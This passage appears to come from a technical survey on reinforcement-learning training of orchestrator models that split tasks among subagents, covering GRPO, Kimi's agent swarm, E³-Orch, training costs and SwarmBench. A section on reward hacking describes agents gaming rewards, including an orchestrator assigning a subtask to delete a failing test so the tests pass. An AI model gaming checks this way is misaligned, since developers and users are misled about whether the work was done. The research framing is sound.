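In reinforcement learning, an orchestrator model splits the same problem into subtasks in several ways, subagents carry out each version, and training makes the splits with better results more likely. Unlike most of the options in the previous section, these subtasks are sentences that a person can read. But the main reward usually depends on the final answer, so it gives little information about which subtasks helped.

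### One training step

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 while training models to solve maths problems. In its original form, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and training compares them. An orchestrator writes a group of decompositions instead. One training step goes like this:

1. The orchestrator reads a problem and writes several decompositions, which differ because the model generates text with some randomness.
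2. Subagents carry out each decomposition.
3. Software scores each result.
4. Training makes decompositions that scored above the group's average more likely, and those that scored below it less likely.

The size of each change depends on the decomposition's advantage:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose the orchestrator writes four decompositions for the calendar bug. Each earns a reward of 1 if the repaired program passes its tests, 0.5 if the program fails them, and 0 if software can't read the decomposition. If two lead to programs that pass, one leads to a program that fails, and one can't be read, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.625 and their standard deviation is about 0.41.

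| Decomposition | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate, reproduce, patch, validate | Tests pass | 1 | +0.90 |
| Locate, patch, validate | Tests pass | 1 | +0.90 |
| Patch | Tests fail | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| A badly formatted list | Nothing runs | 0 | −1.51 |

Training applies the same advantage to everything the orchestrator wrote in a given decomposition, so the two successful decompositions get equal credit even though one of them never reproduced the crash. A pointless subtask in a successful decomposition would also become more likely. Training can separate useful subtasks from those that just happened to be in a successful decomposition only by averaging over many groups.

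If all four decompositions earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Good training problems are therefore those the system solves sometimes but not always.

### The Conductor

Nielsen and colleagues used the same three reward values to train the Conductor, the small orchestrator from the first section. Its output lists the subtasks, the workers and what each worker may read. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The Conductor's workers included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models with about 30 billion parameters, all much larger than the Conductor itself.

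The training set had 960 problems in maths, general knowledge, reasoning and programming. Each of the 200 training steps used four problems and 64 decompositions of each, for a total of 51,200 decompositions. The Conductor could use up to five subtasks per problem.

Early in training, the model's subtasks were sensible but rarely included checking. By the end, it was assigning some workers to plan, telling workers to share their reasoning, and adding steps to verify and refine the answer. It also learned to use more subtasks for harder problems. Multiple-choice questions typically got one or two, while programming problems often got three or four.

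The Conductor also learned which worker suited which job. It got its best programming results by having Gemini and Claude plan the solution and GPT-5 write the final code. Earlier in training, it had tried GPT-5 as a planner and got much worse results. In another set of programming tasks, GPT-5 sometimes broke strict formatting rules when it did the final check, and giving that job to a much smaller model fixed the problem.

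These strategies came from both reward and the Conductor's prompt, which contained examples of decompositions that had worked. The Conductor scored 58.3% on programming when the examples came from the same kinds of task as the training problems, and 64.3% when they came from other kinds. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that familiar examples let the model copy a ready-made strategy instead of looking for a better one.

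The researchers also trained a version of the Conductor with 3 billion parameters. It learned to pick the same workers as the larger version but scored lower on programming. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger version's better-written subtask instructions.

The table compares the Conductor with whichever worker did best on each test. In the "full" columns, the workers could reason at length. In the "capped" columns, each reply could have at most 4,096 tokens and the workers used their lowest reasoning settings, as they did during training. "Familiar" means new questions from the kinds of task used in training.

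| Test | Kind of task | Best worker (full) | Conductor (full) | Best worker (capped) | Conductor (capped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | Familiar | 99.0 | 99.4 | 85.3 | 89.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | Familiar | 93.5 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 93.1 |
| RLPR (reasoning) | Familiar | 42.2 | 44.8 | 39.6 | 42.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Familiar | 82.9 | 83.9 | 57.5 | 64.3 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | Unseen | 90.8 | 93.3 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
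| BigCodeBench (programming) | Unseen | 37.5 | 37.9 | 35.8 | 37.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Unseen | 84.8 | 87.5 | 75.3 | 81.3 |

The Conductor beat its best worker on every test, including the unseen tasks, but with full budgets its lead was at most 2.7 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so a lead of 2.5 points there is less than one question.

The Conductor's lead was larger with capped budgets, partly because a team of workers can write more than one worker can. But the extra writing explains only part of the lead. Across the four familiar tests, the Conductor averaged 72.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 67.6% with a limit five times as long, and no worker averaged more than 64.5% when it could revise its answer up to five times.

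### Kimi K2.5's agent swarm

The Conductor normally writes out all the subtasks before any worker starts. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes an orchestrator that can create subagents at any point in a run. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open model K2.5, calls this arrangement an agent swarm. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as an orchestrator that creates varied subagents during a run and can have them work in parallel.

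Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents run on frozen versions of the model, saved partway through its training, and the orchestrator treats their reports like the results of any other tool. To save computing power, Kimi Team began with small subagents and moved to larger ones later.

The training tasks were hard for a single agent to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. Some required searching many independent sources, and others involved long documents or many downloads. No prompt included instructions to work in parallel, so the orchestrator had to learn during training that doing so helped.

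The reward has three parts:

```
reward = λ1 × parallel + λ2 × finish + performance
```

"Performance" measures the quality of the final result. The other two parts correct two bad habits that an orchestrator can learn.

In serial collapse, the orchestrator stops creating subagents and does everything itself. This can happen because an untrained orchestrator splits tasks badly. If splitting tasks fails more often than working alone early on, training makes splitting rarer, and the orchestrator never gets enough practice to improve. The "parallel" part counters this by rewarding the orchestrator for creating subagents.

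That reward can in turn encourage spurious parallelism, where the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. For the calendar bug, it might send ten subagents to read the same file. The "finish" part therefore rewards the share of subtasks that subagents complete. This discourages impossible or empty assignments, but not easy, useless ones such as "list the files in the calendar folder".

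To address this, Kimi Team shrink the weights on both parts, λ1 and λ2, to zero during training, so that only performance counts by the end. For example, if λ1 starts at 0.2 and the orchestrator gets the full parallel reward whenever it splits a task, a correct answer earns 1.2 with splitting and 1.0 without it, even if splitting contributed nothing. Once λ1 reaches zero, both earn 1.0, and splitting increases the reward only when it leads to better results. Kimi Team do not report the actual weights or how quickly they shrink.

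### Counting the longest branch

Kimi Team also limit each run by its critical steps, a measure of how long the run takes when subagents work at the same time. A run consists of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts and may start a group of subagents, and the stage lasts until the slowest one finishes:

```
critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + longest subagent's steps)
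```

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start four subagents, which take 10, 12, 8 and 30 steps. The stage takes 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps, although the subagents take 60 steps in total. If the orchestrator divides the same work evenly, each subagent takes 15 steps and the stage takes only 16 critical steps.

Creating more subagents therefore helps only if it shortens the longest branch. Adding a fifth subagent with 5 steps of work to the uneven group would leave the measure at 31. The measure favors balanced splits, and adding empty subtasks does not lower it.

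However, the formula measures only waiting time, so it doesn't penalize using many subagents at once. A hundred subagents that each take 15 steps still count as 16 critical steps, the same as four, but use 25 times as much computing. Something else has to limit the total amount of work.

### What the swarm achieved

Kimi Team compared the swarm with K2.5 working as a single agent. BrowseComp tests agents on research questions that need many steps of web browsing. WideSearch tests whether an agent can collect a large set of facts, and its score combines how many of the right items the agent found with how many of its items were right.

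| Test | Single agent | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The company designed its own test to favour parallel work, such as reading more than 100 documents, so the large gain on that test is unsurprising.

On BrowseComp, much of the gain may come from keeping each agent's context short. A single agent scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm, when the software discarded the agent's history as its context filled up. Kimi Team describes subagents as a form of context management.

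The swarm was also faster. On WideSearch, a single agent took 3 times as long to reach a score of 30% and 4.5 times as long to reach 70%.

These comparisons don't show how much of the benefit came from reinforcement learning, because an untrained K2.5 with the same subagents might also have beaten a single agent. The training records do show accuracy and the amount of parallel work rising together. But *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this field, notes that the company has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the method.

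Moonshot's K2.6 can use larger swarms than its predecessor, K2.5, but its training appears similar. K2.5 could use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, according to Zhang, while Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. A help page, Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, still describes frozen subagents, a trained orchestrator and a three-part reward. It calls one part of the reward "true parallelism achieved", whereas the K2.5 report describes a reward for creating subagents. The page is too brief to show whether the formula changed.

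The next model, K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi (2026), compared with about 1 trillion for K2.5. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, the help page for the K3 version, lists the same training method and limits as for K2.6.

### Why is it hard to credit a decision to split?

To judge a decision to split, a researcher would want to know what would have happened without it. An ordinary run can't provide that, because the orchestrator either splits the task or doesn't. Comparing runs that split with runs that didn't can be misleading, as this invented example shows:

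| | Split | Not split |
|---|---|---|
| Easy bugs | 18 of 20 fixed (90%) | 68 of 80 fixed (85%) |
| Hard bugs | 40 of 80 fixed (50%) | 8 of 20 fixed (40%) |
| All bugs | 58 of 100 fixed (58%) | 76 of 100 fixed (76%) |

Splitting helped with both easy and hard bugs. It looks harmful overall because the orchestrator mostly split the hard ones.

GRPO avoids this mistake by comparing attempts at the same problem. That is enough for the Conductor's decision about how to start, because every decomposition in a group begins from the same prompt. But the problem returns when an orchestrator makes decisions throughout a run. For example, it may create subagents mainly after its own attempts have failed, when the run is already less likely to succeed. Zhang concludes that ordinary training runs can't isolate the effect of a split unless some runs try both splitting and not splitting from the same point,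 or researchers make strong assumptions about what would have happened under the untried choice.

Assigning credit is harder in longer runs. If a run of 1,000 decisions earns one reward, and every decision gets equal credit, the effect of any single decision is hard to distinguish from chance. Zhang notes that most academic methods train on runs of 10 to 100 steps, far shorter than the runs that Moonshot reports. Results from these academic methods may therefore overstate how well credit assignment works in long runs.

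The subagents add more noise. A good split can fail because one subagent misreads a file, and a bad split can succeed because a capable subagent ignores its instructions and fixes the whole bug.

### Comparing decisions from the same point

*E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rerunning parts of a task. Its orchestrator works towards one intermediate goal, or milestone, at a time. For each milestone, it writes a dependency graph of subtasks and assigns an executor to each subtask. Once the executors finish, it uses their combined results to choose the next milestone or give a final answer.

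For the calendar, the first milestone might be "find the cause of the crash". One executor could read the date code while another reads the error log. If they report that a library is outdated, the next milestone can be "update the library and confirm that the tests pass".

During training, the system first completes several runs of the same task. It then returns to some of the orchestrator's decisions, keeps everything that happened before them, and has the orchestrator choose again. Everything after the new choice also runs again. The result is a tree whose branches share a history up to one decision:

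```
                                    +--> read date code and log together --> fixed
                                    |
find the cause of the crash --------+--> read date code only ------------> not fixed
                                    |
                                    +--> read log only ------------------> fixed
```

Here the system keeps the milestone and changes only the plan, but it can also replace both. Either way, the branches provide a comparison that ordinary runs lack, although chance still affects what happens after each decision.

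E³-Orch gives each decision three rewards.

**Performance** depends on how many of the runs that followed the decision succeeded. A simple success rate would treat 1 success in 2 runs the same as 4 in 8, although the larger sample is better evidence. E³-Orch instead calculates the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in the same number of runs. It starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely. For k successes in n runs, the formula is:

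```
performance = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)
```

B is the beta function, a standard function in probability. These are some of the values:

| Successful runs | Performance reward |
|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.95 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.99 |

Under this formula, a decision that succeeds in four of eight runs gets a slightly higher reward than one that succeeds in two of two, because the reward measures confidence that the decision is better than total failure rather than how often it succeeds.

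A decision's **token use** score depends on how many tokens of further work it leads to, compared with the alternatives from the same point. If three alternatives lead to 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens, they score about +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

**Planning completeness** is 1 if the decision is well formed and the system can carry it out, and 0 otherwise. A plan must contain the required fields, have no circular dependencies and name executors that exist, and its execution must produce a result. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure whether the plan covers the whole job, so a repair plan with no tests could still earn the full reward.

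The system converts each reward into its own advantage and then adds the three advantages with fixed weights. If it added the raw rewards first, a successful but expensive decision could have the same total as a cheap failure. The cost reward could also dominate the total, because it can easily range from −1 to +1, while the performance reward always lies between 0.5 and 1.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. They used small executors based, like the orchestrator, on Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives the average score, then the cost-weighted number of executor tokens per task, in thousands.

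| Version | Maths | Simulated chores and shopping | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3% (6.2) | 66.5% (3.3) | 14.2% (10.4) |
| Separate runs, no shared history | 48.8% (7.8) | 62.3% (4.4) | 10.0% (11.8) |
| No cost reward | 50.6% (11.3) | 65.1% (5.7) | 13.5% (12.9) |
| Raw rewards added together first | 50.5% (7.2) | 64.5% (3.5) | 12.9% (10.9) |

Replacing the tree with separate runs lowered scores the most. Removing the cost reward lowered them by only 0.7 to 1.7 points but raised token use by 24% to 82%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice that the orchestrator had become wasteful. Using the average success rate instead of the probability formula lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points, so the formula seems useful even though it is odd.

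E³-Orch also had the best score on all seven test sets, beating the strongest alternative by 0.7 to 3.8 points. The comparison is fairly strong because every method used the same executors and tools, and every alternative with an orchestrator used the same base model for it as E³-Orch did. E³-Orch still led when the researchers replaced the small executors with GPT-5-mini without retraining the orchestrator.

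The trained orchestrator ran between 17% and 40% of its executor calls in parallel. It also learned when to use the stronger, more expensive of its two executors. During training, the share of calls sent to the cheaper executor rose from 59% to 75% on maths problems and fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household chores.

### What freezing the subagents solves and gives up

The Conductor, K2.5 and E³-Orch all train the orchestrator and leave the models that carry out the subtasks unchanged. This makes training more stable. If those models changed too, a split that had worked well might stop working, and the orchestrator would be learning from outdated results. Zhang cites evidence that GRPO can become unstable when researchers apply it to several agents without adjusting the advantages for each agent.

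Freezing the subagents also means that training doesn't have to work out how much the orchestrator and each subagent contributed to a result. Kimi Team point out that whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents did good work. Rewarding every subagent for the final result would therefore reinforce some mistakes and punish some good work. Freezing is the only option when the subagents are commercial models such as GPT-5, whose parameters outsiders can't change.

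But it doesn't determine which of the orchestrator's own decisions deserve credit. If a sensible split fails because a subagent makes a mistake, the orchestrator still gets the low reward. Training may then teach the orchestrator to avoid that split, when it would be better to make the subagent more reliable.

Frozen subagents also never learn to work well in a team. In the calendar repair, a subagent might keep returning a patch without saying which tests it ran. The orchestrator can learn to ask for that information in every assignment, but the subagent won't learn to include it unprompted. The habits the orchestrator develops to work around such weaknesses may not suit other subagents.

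After its main training, the Conductor rarely used the open models, because the commercial ones were better at most tasks. Nielsen and colleagues partly fixed this with a short period of extra training in which each problem came with a random selection of workers. With only open models available, the Conductor then beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%, and with only commercial ones it did as well as before.

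E³-Orch handles new executors by giving the orchestrator a written profile of each executor's abilities, cost and tools. Its performance improved when the researchers added a third executor after training. MasRouter, another trained system, got worse when they extended its executors in the same way.

Researchers have also tried training the subagents. Zhang describes a method called SHARP that gives each agent individual credit by estimating its Shapley value, which is the average change in the result when that agent joins different combinations of the others. The number of combinations doubles with each additional agent. Assigning credit is much harder in a swarm that can create 300 subagents, with a different set in each run, and Zhang lists this as an open problem.

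### Rewards that encourage bad decompositions

Spurious parallelism is an example of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn reward without doing what the designers wanted. Zhang describes several other forms that affect teams of agents:

| What earns reward | What agents may learn to do | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The team's final result, shared equally | Contribute little and receive full credit | Estimate each agent's contribution |
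| A judge's rating of each message | Write longer messages | Reward how the discussion turns out |
| Successful tool calls | Make many unnecessary calls | Reward calls only if the task succeeds |
| Approval from a similar language model | Drift towards whatever that model accepts | Train the judge against formal checks |

Each additional reward can help a model learn sooner but also gives it something else to exploit. Zhang suggests this may explain why reported improvements are often smaller for methods with many detailed rewards than for methods with simple ones. The studies use different tasks and baselines, so this is only a hypothesis.

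K2.5 limits the problem by fading out the extra rewards before training ends. E³-Orch keeps its cost and planning rewards throughout training and relies on their weights being low enough that performance still matters most. If the cost weight were too high, the orchestrator could earn a high reward by giving up early on difficult problems.

Even a reward for the final result can train an orchestrator to assign the wrong subtasks if the check behind the reward is flawed. An orchestrator that gets a reward of 1 whenever the calendar's tests pass could learn to assign the subtask "remove the test for 29 February". Unlike the hierarchical planner described earlier, it doesn't need a hand-written method to produce that subtask. To prevent this, the software that scores the result would have to use tests that the subagents can't edit.

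## How do the approaches compare on cost and adaptability?

Hand-written rules mostly take labour, prompting costs money on every run, and training costs a large sum before the first real task. Prompting adapts most easily to new kinds of task. A trained orchestrator can be cheaper to run, and it can work with unfamiliar tools or models if its training included enough variety. Much of this comparison is indirect because researchers have mostly tested the approaches separately.

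### Four kinds of cost

Writing costs are the labour of producing rules or prompts. Training also requires people to write practice tasks and software that scores the results. Training costs are the computing needed before release. Running costs are the model calls and tools that each task uses. Maintenance costs arise whenever the tasks, tools or models change.

A method that saves work at one stage can add work or expense at another. SHOP2's rules took great effort to write, but its planner needed no training. A planning prompt takes little time to write, but a company pays for extra tokens on every task.

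A company that trains a model may also have to retrain it after redesigning its tools. Zhang points out that the harness determines what a model sees and which actions it can take. A model trained in one harness may therefore behave differently in another.

### Why trial runs dominate the cost of training

Reinforcement learning alternates between trial runs, in which the model attempts a batch of tasks, and updates based on the results. Each update changes the model, so the next update needs new trial runs.

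For an orchestrator, one trial run includes all the work of its subagents. Zhang estimates its cost like this:

```
cost of a run = sum over subagents of (tokens × cost per token + tool calls × cost per call)
                + the orchestrator's own cost
```

If an orchestrator starts 20 subagents that use 50,000 tokens each, one run uses a million tokens, not counting the orchestrator's own. If training compares eight runs of each problem and uses 256 problems per update, each update needs about two billion tokens.

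Trial runs are also slow, because an agent must wait for each tool's result before it chooses the next action. *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this while training an 8-billion-parameter model to repair software. Trial runs took 81.8% of the total time, even with four times as many graphics processors (GPUs) as the update stage. Increasing the GPUs for trial runs from 16 to 24 shortened them by only 10.3%. The researchers estimate that even with unlimited GPUs, the runs would take 216 seconds per batch, compared with 164 seconds for the update.

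*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites other measurements with similar shares of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% when each update waits for its trial runs to finish. The slowest runs then determine the total time.

### ParaAgent's training budget

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what went into training a 4-billion-parameter model of the same name. The model searches a library for useful tools, writes a dependency graph of the calls it needs, and makes independent calls in parallel. It directs tools rather than subagents, but its training has the same two stages.

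| Ingredient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 16 Nvidia H200 GPUs |
| Demonstrations to imitate first | 10,906, written by a team of five prompted agents |
| Reinforcement learning problems | 16,384, each used twice |
| Updates | 128, with 256 problems in each |
| Trial runs | 262,144 (eight per problem each time) |
| Simulated tools | A 14-billion-parameter model, trained on 241,949 examples of real requests and responses |
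| Judge of the answers | A 235-billion-parameter model |

Each trial run could last up to 15 turns. The researchers also used language models to make about 3.4 million judgements about which tools depend on which others. They don't report training time or price, but the table shows that the small model at the centre of the project accounts for only part of the work.

The training more than doubled the model's success rate on ToolBench, a set of tasks that require finding and using tools. The original model succeeded 22.1% of the time. Imitating the demonstrations raised this to 31.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 49.7%.

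*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports training a research agent for about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for an earlier agent with similar scores. The saving came mainly from needing only 140 updates to match what the earlier agent achieved in 1,900. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) compares four ways of training small tool-using models, which took 20 to 170 hours on eight GPUs. Those times exclude labelling data and building practice environments, which some of the methods need.

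### When does training pay for itself?

Here is a hypothetical case. Training an orchestrator costs $10,000, and the trained system saves $0.20 on every task compared with a prompted one:

```
tasks needed to break even = training cost / saving per task
                           = $10,000 / $0.20
                           = 50,000
```

A company with 100 tasks a day would break even after 500 days, and one with 10,000 tasks a day after five. The same calculation applies to hand-written rules, because 100 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour also costs $10,000.

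*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) puts the cost of training a 32-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems with tools at roughly $10,000, based on about 20,000 GPU-hours at $0.50 each. At $2 an hour, the same training would cost $40,000 and take 200,000 tasks to pay off.

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) measured a similar saving in *ToolOrchestra*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator to choose among search tools, small specialist models and large models such as GPT-5. They rewarded it for correct answers, while also accounting for money, time and the user's preferences. On two sets of difficult questions, it cost an average of 9.2 cents per task, while GPT-5 with ordinary tools cost 30.2 cents and scored slightly lower. Without the training, the same small model cost 27.6 cents with the same tools and models to choose from, so training saved 18.4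 cents per task.

The simple calculation leaves out several costs:

- **Hosting.** A company that trains its own model may have to keep servers running for it. If they cost $1,000 a month, the first 5,000 tasks each month only cover the servers.
- **Mistakes.** If each failure costs $5 to fix, failing four percentage points more often cancels the whole saving.
- **Retraining.** If the company has to retrain the orchestrator after 30,000 tasks, it never reaches the break-even point.

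Low traffic therefore favours prompting, but avoiding training doesn't guarantee a low bill. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), an agent without any learning method cost $43.60 to run on a set of simulated household chores, and adding a memory of past attempts raised the cost to $188.80.

### Adapting to surprises during a run

Adaptability covers three abilities: handling surprises during a run, taking on new kinds of task, and using new tools or workers. A system can be good at one and poor at another.

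Hand-written rules handle a surprise, such as the calendar's outdated library, only if somebody wrote a branch for it.

A prompted agent can respond to problems that nobody listed in advance if it can change its plan. Yue and colleagues tested this on ToolBench, using GPT-4.1 with three prompting methods. One version of the agent received a fixed set of tools at the start, while the other could search for more during the run. Searching during the run raised the success rate by 18 to 28 percentage points, depending on the prompting method, because the agent could recover when its first tools were wrong or broken.

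Training alone doesn't make a system adaptable. ParaAgent can search again after a tool fails, and Kimi K2.5 can create subagents at any point, but the Conductor normally assigns every subtask before any worker starts. The learned options described earlier choose each action from the current situation, so they can react to small changes. No study directly compares how rules, prompted plans, learned options and trained orchestrators handle the same unexpected events.

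### Adapting to new kinds of task

Prompting has the clearest advantage in adaptability because a model can write a plan for an unfamiliar task without anyone adding a rule first, though the plan is not always good.

Trained orchestrators can carry some of their skill over to new tasks. The Conductor beat its best worker on three kinds of task that weren't in its training. ParaAgent's results suggest that the benefit of training may shrink on new tasks. ParaAgent was trained on tasks from ToolBench, and it solved 59.9% of that benchmark's separate test tasks within two attempts, compared with 47.7% for the best prompting method using the same small model. On API-Bank, which wasn't among its training sources, it solved 24%, compared with 18%. API-Bank has only 50 tasks, so that lead amounts to three tasks.

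Learned options have transferred more narrowly. Wayfarer's options worked in new rooms of the same game, and the agents that Kobayashi and colleagues trained combined familiar subgoals into longer sequences. Neither experiment tested an agent on an entirely different task, and no direct comparison with language-model planners exists.

### Adapting to new tools and workers

Replacing one part of a rule-based workflow is easy if the new part does the same job, as when BLAgent replaced the fault-finding stage of Agentless. A tool that does something new usually needs a new rule. With prompting, a developer can describe the new tool in the prompt, but long lists of irrelevant tools make planning less accurate.

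Su and colleagues tested how training affects this kind of adaptability. They varied the available tools and their prices during training, then gave the orchestrator worker models it had never used. The table compares the trained orchestrator with the same 8-billion-parameter model before training. Costs are averages over the first two tests.

| Orchestrator | Workers | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES (factual questions) | τ²-Bench (tool use) | Cost per task |
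|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Original set | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents |
| Trained | Original set | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents |
| Untrained | New set | 12.6 | 34.9 | 38.3 | 37.9 cents |
| Trained | New set | 22.0 | 73.8 | 48.8 | 34.8 cents |

With the new workers, the trained orchestrator still gave better results than the untrained one, so its skill wasn't limited to particular workers. Both scored lower than before, which suggests that the new workers were less suited to these tasks. Training also saved less money, 3.1 cents per task instead of 18.4. At that rate, $10,000 of training would take more than 320,000 tasks to pay off, not counting any value from the better answers.

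Some trained systems adapt less well. Unlike E³-Orch, MasRouter dropped 7.8 to 9.0 points when Liu and colleagues extended its set of executors or their descriptions. MasRouter beat MAS-ZERO, an orchestration method without training, on five of seven tests with small executors, but did worse on all seven with GPT-5-mini as the executor.

Learned options usually depend on the actions and observations in their training environment. The experiments described earlier didn't test whether these options can adapt to new tools or workers.

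### SwarmBench: ten models as orchestrators

*SwarmBench*, from August 2026, tests how well models orchestrate without training them for the test. It has 400 samples, 50 for each of eight tasks:

- **Maths:** solve a competition problem in steps.
- **Downloads:** find about 11 correct files among misleading copies.
- **Documents:** answer questions about more than 24 long documents.
- **Reviews:** assess a research paper from several points of view.
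- **Faults:** find the cause of a software failure in logs and measurements.
- **Treasure:** direct helpers that search a hidden map for keys and chests.
- **Surveys:** write a long article that combines several papers.
- **Web search:** collect facts from the web into a table.

Ten models each served as the orchestrator. All used the same tools and chose subagents from the same six cheaper models. Each task has its own scoring method, with a maximum score of 100.

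| Orchestrator | Maths | Downloads | Documents | Reviews | Faults | Treasure | Surveys | Web search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 48.8 | 77.2 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 48.2 | 38.7 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 46.9 | 81.4 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.0 | 67.1 | 29.5 | 75.5 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 45.8 | 35.2 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0 | 79.5 | 32.1 | 76.5 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 42.6 | 30.4 | 40.4 |
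| GLM-5.1 | 61.0 | 71.4 | 39.0 | 78.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 29.3 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.5 | 55.9 | 31.3 | 78.0 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 30.7 | 29.6 | 38.6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 65.4 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 35.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 | 78.2 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 40.5 | 19.1 | 33.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.1 | 36.5 | 22.5 | 76.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 40.7 | 12.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 21.7 | 21.6 | 50.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.9 | 11.3 | 25.2 |

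Kimi K2.5 came ninth, even though Moonshot had trained it specifically for orchestration. It did better at finding faults and treasure, where it came second to GPT-5.4. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because a score near 60% on 50 maths problems has a standard error of about 7 points.

The unfamiliar setting may explain much of K2.5's low score. Moonshot's own swarm scored 79.0% on WideSearch, while K2.5 scored 12.1 on the web search questions SwarmBench selected from it. SwarmBench also gave K2.5 an unfamiliar harness and weaker subagents than it had in training. The result suggests that the training may not carry over well to other settings, but it doesn't show that the training failed.

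### More subagents, but not more speed

*SwarmBench* measures speed in two ways. The parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running at once, counting only the time when at least one is running. The parallelism gain compares the total time of all model and tool calls with the actual length of the run:

```
gain = (total model time + total tool time) / actual time
```

Suppose five subagents work in parallel for 2 minutes each, and the orchestrator then spends 8 minutes combining their results. The rate is 5, but the gain is only (10 + 8) / 10 = 1.8. If three subagents work in parallel for 5 minutes each and combining takes 1 minute, the rate is 3 and the gain is (15 + 1) / 6, or about 2.7.

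K2.5 had the highest rate of the ten models, but Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain, with a moderate rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer subagents at once than K2.5 and gained at least as much. A high gain doesn't prove the swarm saved time, because the formula also counts wasted work. For example, ten subagents that all read the same file would have a gain of nearly 10.

Spending more didn't reliably improve results. Higher cost generally went with higher scores on maths and downloads, but not on documents, reviews, faults, surveys or web search. Qwen3-30B, the smallest orchestrator, often did worse than the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and cost more, since poor instructions can lead to repeated work.

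A language model judged process quality by reading the traces and giving each orchestrator scores from 0 to 100 for dividing the task, assigning subagents and combining their results. These scores did not depend on whether the final answer was correct. GPT-5.4 had the best and most consistent scores. Across the models, combining results was the weakest skill. The language model's scores correlated fairly well with a person's (0.68 to 0.79).

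### What SwarmBench leaves out

The orchestrator in *SwarmBench* can't use tools or answer a task itself, and the software hides part of the task from it. These restrictions stop a strong model from succeeding through its own knowledge, so the test focuses on delegation. But because the orchestrator has to delegate, it can't decide that a task is too simple to split, which is an important decision in ordinary use.

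The test also includes the six cheap subagent models, each working alone, with average scores from 17.9 to 24.4. GPT-5.4 was not tested alone, so comparing its team with these single agents mixes the effect of teamwork with the effect of a stronger model.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that appears in both roles, averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, though it did worse with a team on downloads and faults. In a further check on four tasks, Haiku working alone could keep revising its answer until it had spent as much as the team. The team still did better on documents, surveys and web search. Extra spending therefore can't fully explain the team's advantage on these tasks, but its access to five other models might.

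### Improving an orchestrator with written lessons

*SwarmBench* also introduces SwarmExp, which improves an orchestrator without retraining it. A language model reads traces of earlier runs and writes three kinds of notes: general workflows, practical tips and profiles of how well each subagent model performs. The software then adds these notes to the orchestrator's context.

The table shows results with GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes the system in the first column of scores. That system creates subagents as needed but runs them one at a time.

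| Task | AOrchestra | Swarm | Swarm with SwarmExp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 36.0 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| Faults | 10.7 | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| Surveys | 43.6 | 48.2 | 54.7 |
| Web search | 38.6 | 38.7 | 41.6 |

The profiles of subagent models were the most useful notes, and removing them lowered scores by an average of 2.5 points. Notes from GPT-5.4's runs also helped other orchestrators in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task.

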